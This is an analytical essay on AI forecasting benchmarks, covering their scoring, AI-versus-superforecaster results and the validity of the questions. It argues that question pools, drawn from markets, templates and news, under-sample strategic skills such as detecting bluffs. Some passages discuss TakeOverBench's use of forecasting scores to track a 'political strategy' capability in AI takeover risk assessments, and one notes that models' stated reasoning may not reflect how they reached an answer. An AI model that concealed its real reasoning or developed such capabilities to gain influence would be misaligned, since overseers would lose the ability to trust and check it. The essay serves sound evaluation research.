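# What forecasting benchmarks ask, and which strategic skills their questions leave out

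## What forecasting benchmarks measure and what their scores are taken to show

A forecasting benchmark tests how well an AI system predicts events. Its organisers collect questions about the future, the system answers each one with a probability, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. The benchmark's question pool is the full set of questions from which the organisers draw the ones they score. These benchmarks became popular partly because models may have been trained on the fixed answers to older benchmarks, but they can't have been trained on events that haven't happened yet. They also allow a direct comparison with skilled human forecasters, who can answer the same questions.

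Researchers, commentators and campaigners now cite forecasting benchmark results as evidence of general intelligence, sound reasoning and even political ability. How well the results support these claims depends on what the questions require, so this section first works through a single question.

### One question, from wording to score

In October 2025 Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities (ASUU) began a two-week "warning strike" against the government. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes the full record of a forecasting question on whether ASUU would go on to declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December.

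That sentence comes with several hundred words of resolution criteria, the written rules that decide which answer was correct. The strike had to begin inside the window, so the warning strike, which had started on 13 October, did not count. A qualifying strike also had to apply to universities across the country and stay in force for 168 uninterrupted hours. The criteria required an official union announcement and reports from at least two reputable Nigerian news outlets as evidence.

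Liptay and colleagues gave the question to an agent, a language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) that can search for and read web pages. Partway through its research, the agent concluded that the answer was already Yes because the warning strike had lasted a week, but two steps later it noticed the start date and dropped that conclusion. Its final forecast was 72%, which relied heavily on the union's announced plan to escalate. A stronger forecasting system built by the same researchers gave 30%, citing progress in the talks on five of the union's seven demands and ASUU's habit of giving the government a few weeks' grace. ASUU suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December. No qualifying strike took place, so the question resolved No.

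The agent made this forecast months after the event, so Liptay and colleagues let it search only an archive of about ten thousand web pages per question, which they had saved when the question was new. This method, called pastcasting, means forecasting events that have already happened using only information from before they did. Researchers can repeat such a test, but only on models whose training data ends early enough. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of events after October. A live benchmark avoids this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answer, but nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions.

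The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean of (*f* − *o*)² over all questions, where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The first two rows below come from Liptay and colleagues; the second concerns a Brazilian recycling and waste bill that the lower house passed in late October 2025. The third row is invented to complete the sum.

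| Question | Outcome | Opus 4.6 agent | Squared error | Stronger system | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUU strike | No (0) | 0.72 | 0.518 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Brazilian bill passes | Yes (1) | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.70 | 0.090 |
| Share index closes above a stated level | Yes (1) | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.339** | | **0.063** |

A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, and the Opus agent did worse than that on these three questions. But Liptay and colleagues chose the two real cases because the agent failed on them. Across the whole benchmark, the agent scored about 0.13 and the stronger system about 0.12.

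Such small gaps matter because of how the expected score is calculated. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is luck, which skill cannot reduce. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the odds. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Being ten percentage points off adds 0.01 to the score on average, which is roughly the gap between the two systems. Scores from different pools are not directly comparable, because a pool full of near-certainties has a small luck term, which lowers (improves) everyone's score.

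A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. Someone who gives a 72% chance to events that happen 72% of the time is well calibrated, but will still score badly on the 28% that don't happen. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that on about a quarter of 287 questions, agents running eight leading models did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast. Some of those misses will be due to bad luck and some to bad judgement, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which are which.

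Most questions are easier to settle than the one about the strike. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) has two types. A dataset question comes from a template applied to a data series, such as whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and the next data release settles it. A market question comes from a prediction market or forecasting platform and is settled by however that platform resolves it. While a market question remains open, *ForecastBench* provisionally scores forecasts against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before, so forecasts that agree with the crowd score well.

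### The main benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) created ForecastBench and recruited the human forecasters for its comparisons. The benchmark is live and mixes market and dataset questions. Its results use a rescaled Brier score, which Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100%, with an uninformed guess scoring 50%.

*FutureEval* (2026) is the AI programme of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform. It includes a leaderboard of models that are all given the same prompt, and bot tournaments that outside developers enter. Professional forecasters answer some of the tournament questions.

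*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes live events from prediction markets. Every model receives the same search results and market prices, and the researchers compare its forecasts with the probabilities those prices imply.

FutureX issues a new set of live questions every week and, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), returns results about two weeks later. The questions have four levels of difficulty. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) gives the levels' weights in the overall score as 10, 20, 30 and 40%, so the open-ended questions in the top two levels count most. FutureX grades answers instead of probabilities, so its results are not Brier scores.

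Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), the source of the ASUU question, holds 1,417 pastcasting questions about October to December 2025. Language-model agents wrote the original questions and later resolved them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* estimates that about 96% of the original questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. Liptay and colleagues then removed doubtful cases.

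### Where AI systems stand against people

AI systems overtook casual forecasters some time ago. In Karger and colleagues' first round, in 2024, the median forecast of 500 members of the public had a Brier score of 0.121, against 0.122 for the best model. The public median then ranked second on the leaderboard. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, as FRI reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

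Committed amateurs are harder for bots to beat than casual ones. Metaculus (2026) entered one of its own bots, a simple one running Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. The bot placed 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. More elaborate bots might have done better.

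The most recent direct contest between bots and professional forecasters is Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Ten of the platform's Pro forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus compared the two teams' pooled forecasts on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative numbers favour the humans. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros had higher total scores than every individual bot. With 99 questions, the team result is consistent with either equal accuracy or a modest human advantage.

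The ForecastBench result is bolder but less well supported. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a long record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. "Indistinguishable" means only that the data could not rule out equal accuracy. FRI had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that FRI warns grows less reliable over time.

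Good Judgment, a firm whose business is superforecasting, objected at once. Its *Not So Fast* calls the human baseline a frozen snapshot of people "working largely alone". "Frozen snapshot" is fair, but "working largely alone" is overstated, because Karger and colleagues moved their 39 superforecasters into a group stage halfway through the nine-day exercise, where they could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

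Good Judgment's other complaint is stronger. It suspects that some systems repeat the market price they see, and it cites an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had scored worse on market questions than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten it. A program that returned the quoted price unchanged would therefore have outscored most of the field, although this does not show that the leading systems copy. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should give a better comparison than any adjustment of the 2024 data.

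Together, the two comparisons put the best AI systems close to professional level in 2026. The spring figures don't fit Metaculus's earlier statement that its Pros led every season "by a large margin", which Good Judgment quotes to support its own case.

### What people conclude from the scores

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, whose system generated BTF-2's questions, open *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* by calling forecasting "a robust measure of general intelligence". Metaculus calls it an "unfalsifiable test of real reasoning", presumably meaning one that nobody can fake, and lists information retrieval, world modelling and judgement under uncertainty as its components. Yang and colleagues more cautiously treat forecasting as a way to examine "core components of intelligence", which they list as reasoning, calibration and the aggregation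 of evidence.

There is some evidence that models that are better in general also tend to forecast better. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), and the older, lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Karger and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between models' Brier scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. But scores on almost any demanding test would probably correlate with general ability, so this correlation doesn't show which particular abilities the questions tested.

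Other papers connect forecasting with power. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced an early set of forecasting questions called Autocast, concedes that better forecasting might add to the "raw power of AI systems". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. One is "political strategy", the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence. The paper's example of a model with this capability is one that can "score highly in forecasting competitions on questions relating to global affairs or political negotiations".

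Two campaigning groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, turned the list into a public tracker, which they announced in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. For political strategy, the tracker shows only the ForecastBench score. On TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page, the groups acknowledge that ForecastBench "does not directly measure political strategy", but defend the choice because forecasting is a basic part of strategic planning and little else is available.

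The defence is reasonable up to a point, but Shevlane and colleagues wrote about questions on global affairs and negotiations, while TakeOverBench uses a score that also covers share prices and economic series. Its top entry, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, had the crowd's forecast in its prompt, so part of what the page displays as political strategy may be the crowd's judgement.

Judging competence by foresight has a precedent in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, where Friedman and Zeckhauser propose "relative foresight" as an objective standard for assessing human foreign-policy makers. They present it as one critical component of competence. Forecasters have not agreed on what an AI victory would mean. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes FRI, which summarized a February 2026 survey by saying that the significance of such a result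 "is debated".

Specialists in testing use the word construct for the ability a test is designed to measure, as distinct from the score. TakeOverBench's construct is close to strategic skill, the ability to anticipate or influence the deliberate choices of others who have their own aims. The ASUU question calls on that ability because the answer depended on a union executive in the middle of a negotiation. Good Judgment points out that FRI's examples of market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, a question that insight into other people's aims does not help answer. A pool can include both kinds of question, with the results averaged into one score. Anyone who takes that score as evidence for or against strategic ability first has to check which skills a system needs to score well on that pool.

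## Listing the strategic skills a question pool should sample

To see which skills a question pool lacks, an auditor needs a list of the skills that the score is supposed to reflect. Counting the questions about share prices, elections and government decisions would not show which skills are missing. Suppose half the questions ask whether central banks will change interest rates. These are all choice questions, whose answers depend mainly on what an identifiable person or body decides to do, yet none of them involves a threat, a lie or a negotiation. The list has to come from outside the pool, because any pool looks complete against a list drawn from its own questions.

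### What makes a score valid

Psychologists and educators faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Three American professional bodies, AERA, APA and NCME, have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. Under its 2014 edition, validity is judged for a particular interpretation of a score and a particular use, not for the test as a whole. A mathematics test may be good for placing students in courses and bad for judging their teachers. Anyone who interprets a score in a way the test's developers didn't propose has to supply evidence for that interpretation. TakeOverBench interprets ForecastBench's accuracy score as a measure of political strategy, so it has to show that the questions support this.

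Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks represent all the important parts of the ability being tested. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways in which tests fall short. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science exam's dense wording penalises poor readers, or too easy, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test.

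Forecasting scores used to measure strategic skill may have both faults. A pool with questions about July temperatures and none about bluffs underrepresents the skill. Including a crowd forecast in the prompt makes the questions easier for reasons irrelevant to that skill, because a system can copy the forecast without thinking about anyone's aims. Difficulty can also be irrelevant. The agent that briefly mistook the Nigerian union's warning strike for a qualifying one made an error about the start date in the rules, not about the union's intentions. But Messick warns that what counts as irrelevant is contentious, because it depends on the construct. In a test of general forecasting, reading the resolution criteria carefully is arguably part of the skill.

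Messick also wants a test's tasks to represent either what people do in the field or what distinguishes experts in it. For strategic questions, the two standards could produce very different pools. Most government decisions are routine, and a forecaster can predict many of them correctly by assuming nothing will change. The decisions that separate good judges from poor ones are probably rarer.

A single score can hide weak skills even when the question pool covers them. Messick notes that in an algebra test with one total score, strength in some skills makes up for weakness in others. The same is true of a mean Brier score, so an auditor needs a separate score for each skill as well as a varied pool.

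### How AI benchmarks compare with this standard

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and an automated screen, and had 29 experts select the final set from what remained and review it.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Some 61% treated the ability being measured as a composite of several others. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12%, the developers took all their test items from datasets that happened to be available. Organisers who use whatever questions a prediction market has open sample in much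 the same way.

These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it misses most of the forecasting benchmarks now in use.

In one worked example, Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but they wanted more clarity where people stretched the results to "logical reasoning". Treating accurate forecasting as evidence of strategic understanding is a similar stretch. Bean and colleagues advise developers to define the ability precisely, state which aspects the test excludes, and measure its components separately.

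### A blueprint for strategic skill

Test designers use a blueprint, a table that maps the skills a test should cover to the types of question it contains. *Unified validity and threats*, a chapter from a measurement textbook, recommends this kind of outline for identifying skills that a test underrepresents.

Most of the rows for strategic skill draw on two classic books. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analyses situations in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The political scientist Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways, treating a government as a single rational actor, as a set of organisations with routines, and as a group of officials who bargain with one another. Neither book lists skills, but the missile crisis provides an example of each skill below.

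Reading an actor's incentives means working out what the actor wants and what it would lose by choosing each option. In September 1962 American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never done anything similar. They underestimated how much the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought he could gain.

Telling a bluff from a commitment means judging whether someone will carry out a threat or promise. Schelling argued that a threat becomes credible when the person making it has visibly given up the option of backing down, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. President Kennedy had warned publicly against offensive missiles in Cuba, and Soviet leaders had to decide whether he meant it. Detecting deception is a related skill, but it concerns existing facts rather than future conduct. Soviet officials assured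 Washington that they were sending defensive weapons when the missiles were already on their way.

Predicting bargaining inside a government or firm means anticipating which faction will prevail or what compromise they will reach. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers were split between an air strike and a naval blockade. A forecaster who treated the United States as a single decision-maker would have missed the argument that determined its response.

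An outside observer has to predict how one side will reply to another's move, such as whether the Soviet ships would turn back once Kennedy had announced the blockade. Kennedy himself had to predict the effects of his own move, for both the blockade and the air strike, before ordering either. Schelling considers predicting the effects of one's own moves central to strategy, because a strategic move works by changing what the other side expects you to do. The last skill is choosing a course of action, which includes carrying it out. Kennedy chose the blockade and then had to manage it from day to day.

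Other authors might list different skills. This list leaves out persuasion, coalition building, and coordination without communication, which Schelling illustrated with two people who must meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place. An auditor interested in these skills can add rows for them.

In the table, the first three columns of answers cover forecasting questions. The last covers tests in which the system has to act.

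| Skill | Data series or sports result | One actor's choice | Reply, if a given move happens | Live game or negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an actor's incentives | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling a bluff from a commitment | No | If a threat or promise is open | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting bargaining inside a government or firm | No | Yes | Yes | If one side has several players |
| Predicting a reply to another's move | No | If the move has already happened | Yes | Yes |
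| Predicting the effect of one's own move | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Detecting deception | No | If the truth comes out in time | If the truth comes out in time | Yes |
| Choosing a course of action | No | No | No | Yes |

To use the blueprint, an auditor replaces the words in each cell with the number of questions in the pool that fit it. Many questions will belong in more than one row. The Nigerian strike question, for example, involved the union's incentives, the seriousness of its plan to escalate, and its likely response to government concessions. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill a problem requires, and the same approach would work here.

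A "Yes" means only that a question can sample the skill. A system might answer the strike question from the union's past habits without considering its aims. Messick therefore asks for evidence that test-takers use the skills being tested, such as recordings of people thinking aloud. An agent's written reasoning is a weak substitute for such recordings, because language models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer.

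However organisers word the questions in the deception row, they can settle a question about a hidden fact only if the fact comes out. The most successful deceptions will therefore be missing from the pool or recorded in it with the wrong answer.

### Predicting a choice and making one

A Brier score can be computed only for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a union going on strike. It can't be used to score a decision about whether the union should strike, because that means comparing the decision's result with what the alternatives would have brought, which nobody observes in real politics.

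Conditional questions partly test whether forecasters can predict how an opponent will respond to a move. Before the blockade, someone could have asked whether Soviet ships would turn back if Kennedy imposed one. Organisers can score forecasts on such a question only if the condition comes true, and must otherwise void it. Kennedy never ordered the air strike, so nobody could have scored a forecast of the Soviet response to it. A leader's decision to order a blockade can also be evidence that it will work. If leaders tend to order blockades when they expect the other side to give way, blockades in the historical record will succeed more often than those ordered regardless of that expectation.

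Simple games avoid these difficulties because the researcher knows every payoff. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use such games to separate two meanings of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and intend. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, which they measure by prediction error. Functional theory of mind is the ability to respond well to that behaviour. They measure it by regret, which is the payoff from the best possible play minus the payoff the player received, summed over all rounds.

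In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret (the points it lost compared with always playing the best move) would have been 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, about the same as for a player who picks moves at random. Random play wins only about one round in three against an opponent that always plays rock, though it is a sensible defence against an unknown opponent. A simple program that kept track of past moves had a regret of only 0.083.

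Those models are old, but more recent work also shows the gap. *EnactToM* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require coordination. On the hard tasks, a model listed as Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. Some of that difference may reflect trouble with the tasks themselves rather than a failure to use what the model knew. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) addresses that failure more directly. It reports that models often failed to pick the most profitable move given their own stated beliefs, and that putting those beliefs in the prompt did not consistently improve their play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

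Forecasting questions can therefore sample the first four skills in the table, some more easily than others, and parts of the next two, but no number of questions can sample the last one.

### One ability or several

Coverage would matter much less if all these skills depended on the same general judgement. Systems that predicted share prices well would also recognise bluffs well, and organisers could ask only the questions that are easiest to write and settle. Bosse and colleagues describe forecasting as a measure of general intelligence, which fits this view.

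Results on other kinds of test give good evidence for a general ability. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each scored on the same twelve benchmarks, which covered areas including academic knowledge, coding and paid professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain such correlations, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared.

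Those who think the skills are separable can reply that a shared factor need not be a shared ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on an earlier leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date cut the factor's share to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no reduction.

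Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. For the four economic benchmarks, a single average explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors improved the predictions modestly under the statistical methods that fitted best, but made them worse under another family of methods. General ability therefore explained most of the variance, and more specific skills may have explained some of the rest. None of the twelve benchmarks tested forecasting or strategy, so it is unknown how much of the variance in strategic skills general ability would leave unexplained. The evidence that skills are separate is strongest for predicting and acting. It is weaker for different kinds of prediction, where it comes mainly from comparisons of models' errors by question type and experiments with human forecasters.

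A version of Zhu's method could test whether strategic skills are separate from general forecasting judgement. Researchers would write a separate set of questions for each row of the blueprint, put them to many systems released at about the same time, and check whether the strategic rows form a separate factor. They would then hold out all the strategic rows together and test how well scores on the remaining questions, such as those on share prices and weather, predict the strategic scores. If the predictions were almost as accurate as the reliability of the strategic scores allowed, the case for one general judgement would be strong.

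The qualification "as well as those scores allowed" matters because luck makes small sets of questions look more different than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation between two sets by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the sets' reliabilities, meaning how closely scores on each set would correlate with scores on a second set of the same kind. Suppose bluff questions and weather questions correlate at 0.60. If both sets have a reliability of 0.65, the corrected correlation is 0.92, and they measure nearly the same ability. If both have a reliability of 0.95, it is 0.63, and they measure clearly different abilities.

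Even a very high correlation between the skills would show only that they rank systems in the same order. TakeOverBench is meant to warn people when AI systems reach a dangerous level, and a ranking is not enough for that. On EnactToM's hard tasks, Gemini-Pro scored higher than OpenAI's o3 both on questions about beliefs (63.3% against 52.5%) and on completing tasks (6.7% against 5.0%, a difference within the margin of error). Someone who saw only the belief scores would probably rank the two models correctly, but would greatly overestimate how well either could complete the tasks.

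## Tracing where the questions come from

When an auditor fills in the blueprint for a real pool, some cells will probably stay empty. To explain the gaps, the auditor has to know how questions got into the pool. Every benchmark has a supply of possible questions and a procedure for choosing among them. If a pool has no questions about bluffs, either the supply contained none or the procedure excluded them, and the organisers would have to fix each fault differently.

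The main benchmarks get their questions in five ways. Prophet Arena copies them from a prediction market, and a program writes half of ForecastBench's questions by filling templates from data series. FutureX builds most of its questions from websites that update often. Language models wrote BTF-2's questions from news articles and company forecasts, while Metaculus employs people to write its tournament questions. The source determines most of what a benchmark's questions are about, but the filters can still change this considerably.

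### Copying from a prediction market

Prophet Arena's questions come from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated outcome occurs. Kalshi groups its contracts into events. For example, "Who will win the 2025-26 NBA Championship?" is an event, and whether each team will win is a separate yes-or-no market within it. Yang and colleagues add 20 unresolved events to the pool every day. They select for popularity (trading volume, liquidity and how much prices move), a balance of domains, and recurring formats.

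Despite the attempt at balance, 76% of the paper's 1,367 events were about sport. Entertainment made up 8%, politics 7% and everything else 9%. All the events had resolved before 11 October 2025.

Sport's large share of the questions probably has several causes. Kalshi charges fees on trades, so it has an incentive to list whatever people want to bet on, and a popularity filter then picks the busiest listings. Yang and colleagues don't break down trading volume by subject, so we can only guess at the size of this effect. Sport also supplies far more events than politics. Major League Baseball schedules 2,430 regular-season games a year, while the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee schedules eight meetings. Each game yields a question in the same format, which probably suits a procedure that looks for recurring formats.

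Sports results are also easy to settle, because a league publishes the final score within hours and hardly anyone disputes it. Questions about public affairs run into problems more often. Metaculus, which concentrates on them, has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

A cutoff date also favours sport, because researchers can score only the events that have resolved by then. Suppose a benchmark adds ten sports events and ten political events a day for 100 days, and that sports events take two days to resolve while political ones take 80. At the end, 980 sports events and 200 political ones will have resolved, so politics will make up only 17% of the events researchers can score, despite being half of those collected.

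The time of year probably affects the mix of topics too. Prophet Arena's sample ran into early October, when baseball's playoffs overlap with the American football season. A sample that ended just after a general election would presumably contain more politics.

Even the 7% may overstate the share of questions in the pool about political decisions, because a question labelled "politics" can be about an indicator instead. In a separate test of what models remembered, Yang and colleagues used 100 older Kalshi events, and the political ones tended to be about indicators such as President Biden's approval rating on a given day. The researchers attribute this to regulatory limits on Kalshi's election markets in 2023, so the mix may have changed by 2025.

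Yang and colleagues argue that taking questions from markets reduces the bias introduced when researchers design their own. It does stop researchers from writing questions that suit a favourite model. But markets are biased towards questions people like to trade on, and for an auditor of strategic skill this bias is more serious.

They did check whether the sports events affected their results. From the 816 events, they drew a smaller set split equally between sport, entertainment, politics and other subjects. The five leading models they compared stayed in the same order. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128 and the market's from 0.188 to 0.149, so the sports events were apparently harder to predict than the rest. This makes sense if many of the matches were close, because luck then has a large effect on the score. However, the balanced set had only 152 events, and the 38 or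 so political ones are too few to show whether the models would rank the same way on politics alone.

### Filling templates from data series

ForecastBench's dataset questions usually ask whether a value will be higher on a future date than on the day of the forecast. The organisers make the important choice when they pick the databases, because a program can then keep producing questions for as long as the data series are updated.

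Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tests a forecasting agent on ForecastBench and describes its sources. There are five databases:

- yfinance, for share prices
- FRED, for American economic statistics
- DBnomics, a collection of statistical series from many providers
- ACLED, for counts of armed conflict and protest
- Wikipedia, for tables on subjects such as chess ratings, swimming world records and vaccines

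When a benchmark generates questions by filling templates from a database, the database almost completely determines what the questions are about. ACLED counts protests, so ForecastBench can include a question about whether protests in Niger will increase. It can't use a template for whether Niger's government will carry out a threat, because no database records that at regular intervals. Someone could compile a dataset of threats and their outcomes, but it would need to be updated on schedule for a template to use it.

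The same facts make topic labels for these questions misleading. A question about protest counts belongs under conflict, and one about a chess player's rating could count as sport, but both come from a template, and a forecaster can approach both by looking at how the numbers have changed in the past.

The market half of ForecastBench comes from four platforms: Polymarket, an exchange like Kalshi; Manifold, whose users write their own questions and bet mostly with play money; Metaculus; and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the policy research organisation RAND. Together they should give a broader mix of questions than a single exchange would, although each platform's questions still reflect its users' interests.

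Market and dataset questions also overlap. Murphy points out that prediction markets list questions about data series too, such as a Polymarket event on what price Bitcoin would hit in May 2026. An auditor who treated every market question as a matter of human judgement would therefore miscount.

Murphy's test set is a useful sample of ForecastBench, but he didn't design it to measure the benchmark's mix of topics. It has 400 questions from two dates, 26 October and 9 November 2025, half of them market questions and half dataset questions. Some questions appear on both dates, so only 355 are distinct. Murphy chose the dates partly to get as many resolved questions as possible, which again favours subjects whose questions resolve quickly.

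Dataset questions make up half of the sample's questions but three-quarters of its outcomes. Each market question in the sample resolves once, while a dataset question can resolve on several dates, so the 200 market questions produced 200 outcomes and the 200 dataset questions produced 591. ForecastBench averages the two halves separately and gives them equal weight in the overall score, so the count of questions is the better guide for this pool.

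### Building questions from websites that update often

FutureX's developers, a team from ByteDance and three universities, wanted new questions every day with answers that a program could collect. *FutureX* (2025) describes how they started with 2,008 websites on subjects such as politics, economics, technology and sport. Language models cut the list to 636 by removing duplicates and sites that didn't update often or couldn't support questions. Human reviewers then cut it to 195, looking especially for ranking lists and sites that update frequently.

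The surviving sites are prediction markets, news sites, entertainment rankings, government sites and live data platforms. The team wrote question templates for all but the prediction markets, with a language model's help. One template is for questions about which car will hold a given rank on a Chinese car-review site, and another is for questions about the highest price a given share will reach on a given day. The program changes the car category, share or date so that the same question doesn't come up every day. Unlike ForecastBench's templates, many of these require a name or a number instead of a yes or no.

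The team filtered questions from prediction markets much more heavily. It collected 487 of them in one week of July 2025 and used language models to remove 294 as harmful or subjective, including one about whether somebody would finish a particular book by the end of the month. It kept only 36 of the remaining 193, to limit the number of yes-or-no questions. A random guess gets half of those right, and the team considered them too easy.

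This reasoning depends on FutureX grading answers as right or wrong, which makes guessing a good strategy on yes-or-no questions. Under the Brier score, guessing scores poorly on most pools, so a benchmark that scored probabilities would have had much less reason to drop these questions. Many questions about whether a government will do something have a yes-or-no answer, so FutureX's choice of scoring rule changed which subjects its pool covers.

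The templates supplied 498 questions for the same week. The 61 daily templates produced seven questions each, or 427 in total, and the 71 weekly templates produced one each. Prediction markets supplied another 36, so 93% of the 534 candidate questions came from templates. A site that publishes a new ranking every day gets seven times as many questions per template as one that publishes weekly, however important its subject is.

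Collecting the answers removes more questions. A program visits each site four times a day to look for the result, and the team drops sites that block it. A question stays in the set only if its answer appears in a predictable place at a predictable time. Share prices and music charts meet this condition, but the outcome of a negotiation often doesn't, because it may appear in a leak, a joint statement or a denial, on any day.

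The developers sorted 1,272 events from 20 July to 3 August 2025 into 11 categories, ranging from politics and sport to cryptocurrency and space. Politics has subcategories for legislation, government policy and several kinds of election. More recent questions in *Futurex Online*, a set on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, include the exact quarterly revenue of the electronics company Keysight and whether the pole vaulter Armand Duplantis would clear 6.20 metres. These two questions, from August 2026, fit the pattern, but they are only an illustration.

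### Generating questions from the news

The system behind BTF-2 starts from a "seed", a piece of text that suggests a subject. Without a seed, language models tend to repeat themselves or propose questions too broad to settle. Bosse and colleagues used 2,500 seeds. Of these, 1,800 were news articles found through GDELT, a project that tracks events in the world's media, and 200 were articles from a similar project called Media Cloud. The other 500 were written revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index.

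The system then worked through the seeds in five steps between 27 September and 2 October 2025:

1. An agent that could search the web read each seed and proposed between one and seven rough questions. The searching mattered because models working from memory invented sources and asked about plans that had already changed, such as a space mission that had moved to the following year. This step produced 14,073 rough questions.
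2. Another agent rewrote each one with precise resolution criteria.
3. Separate agents rated the questions for quality and for ambiguity on a four-point scale. A question had to get the top rating, "great", on both. Quality here meant that more research and better judgement should lead to a better forecast.
4. A further agent judged whether an automated system would be able to find the answer later. Only "very certainly yes" was good enough.
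5. The system grouped similar questions, and a language model removed the duplicates.

In the end, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11%. Bosse and colleagues had also planned to discard questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

The filters worked reasonably well, judging by an outside review of 149 surviving questions. Expert forecasters accepted about 75% of them, and considered 17% trivial or otherwise uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or flawed.

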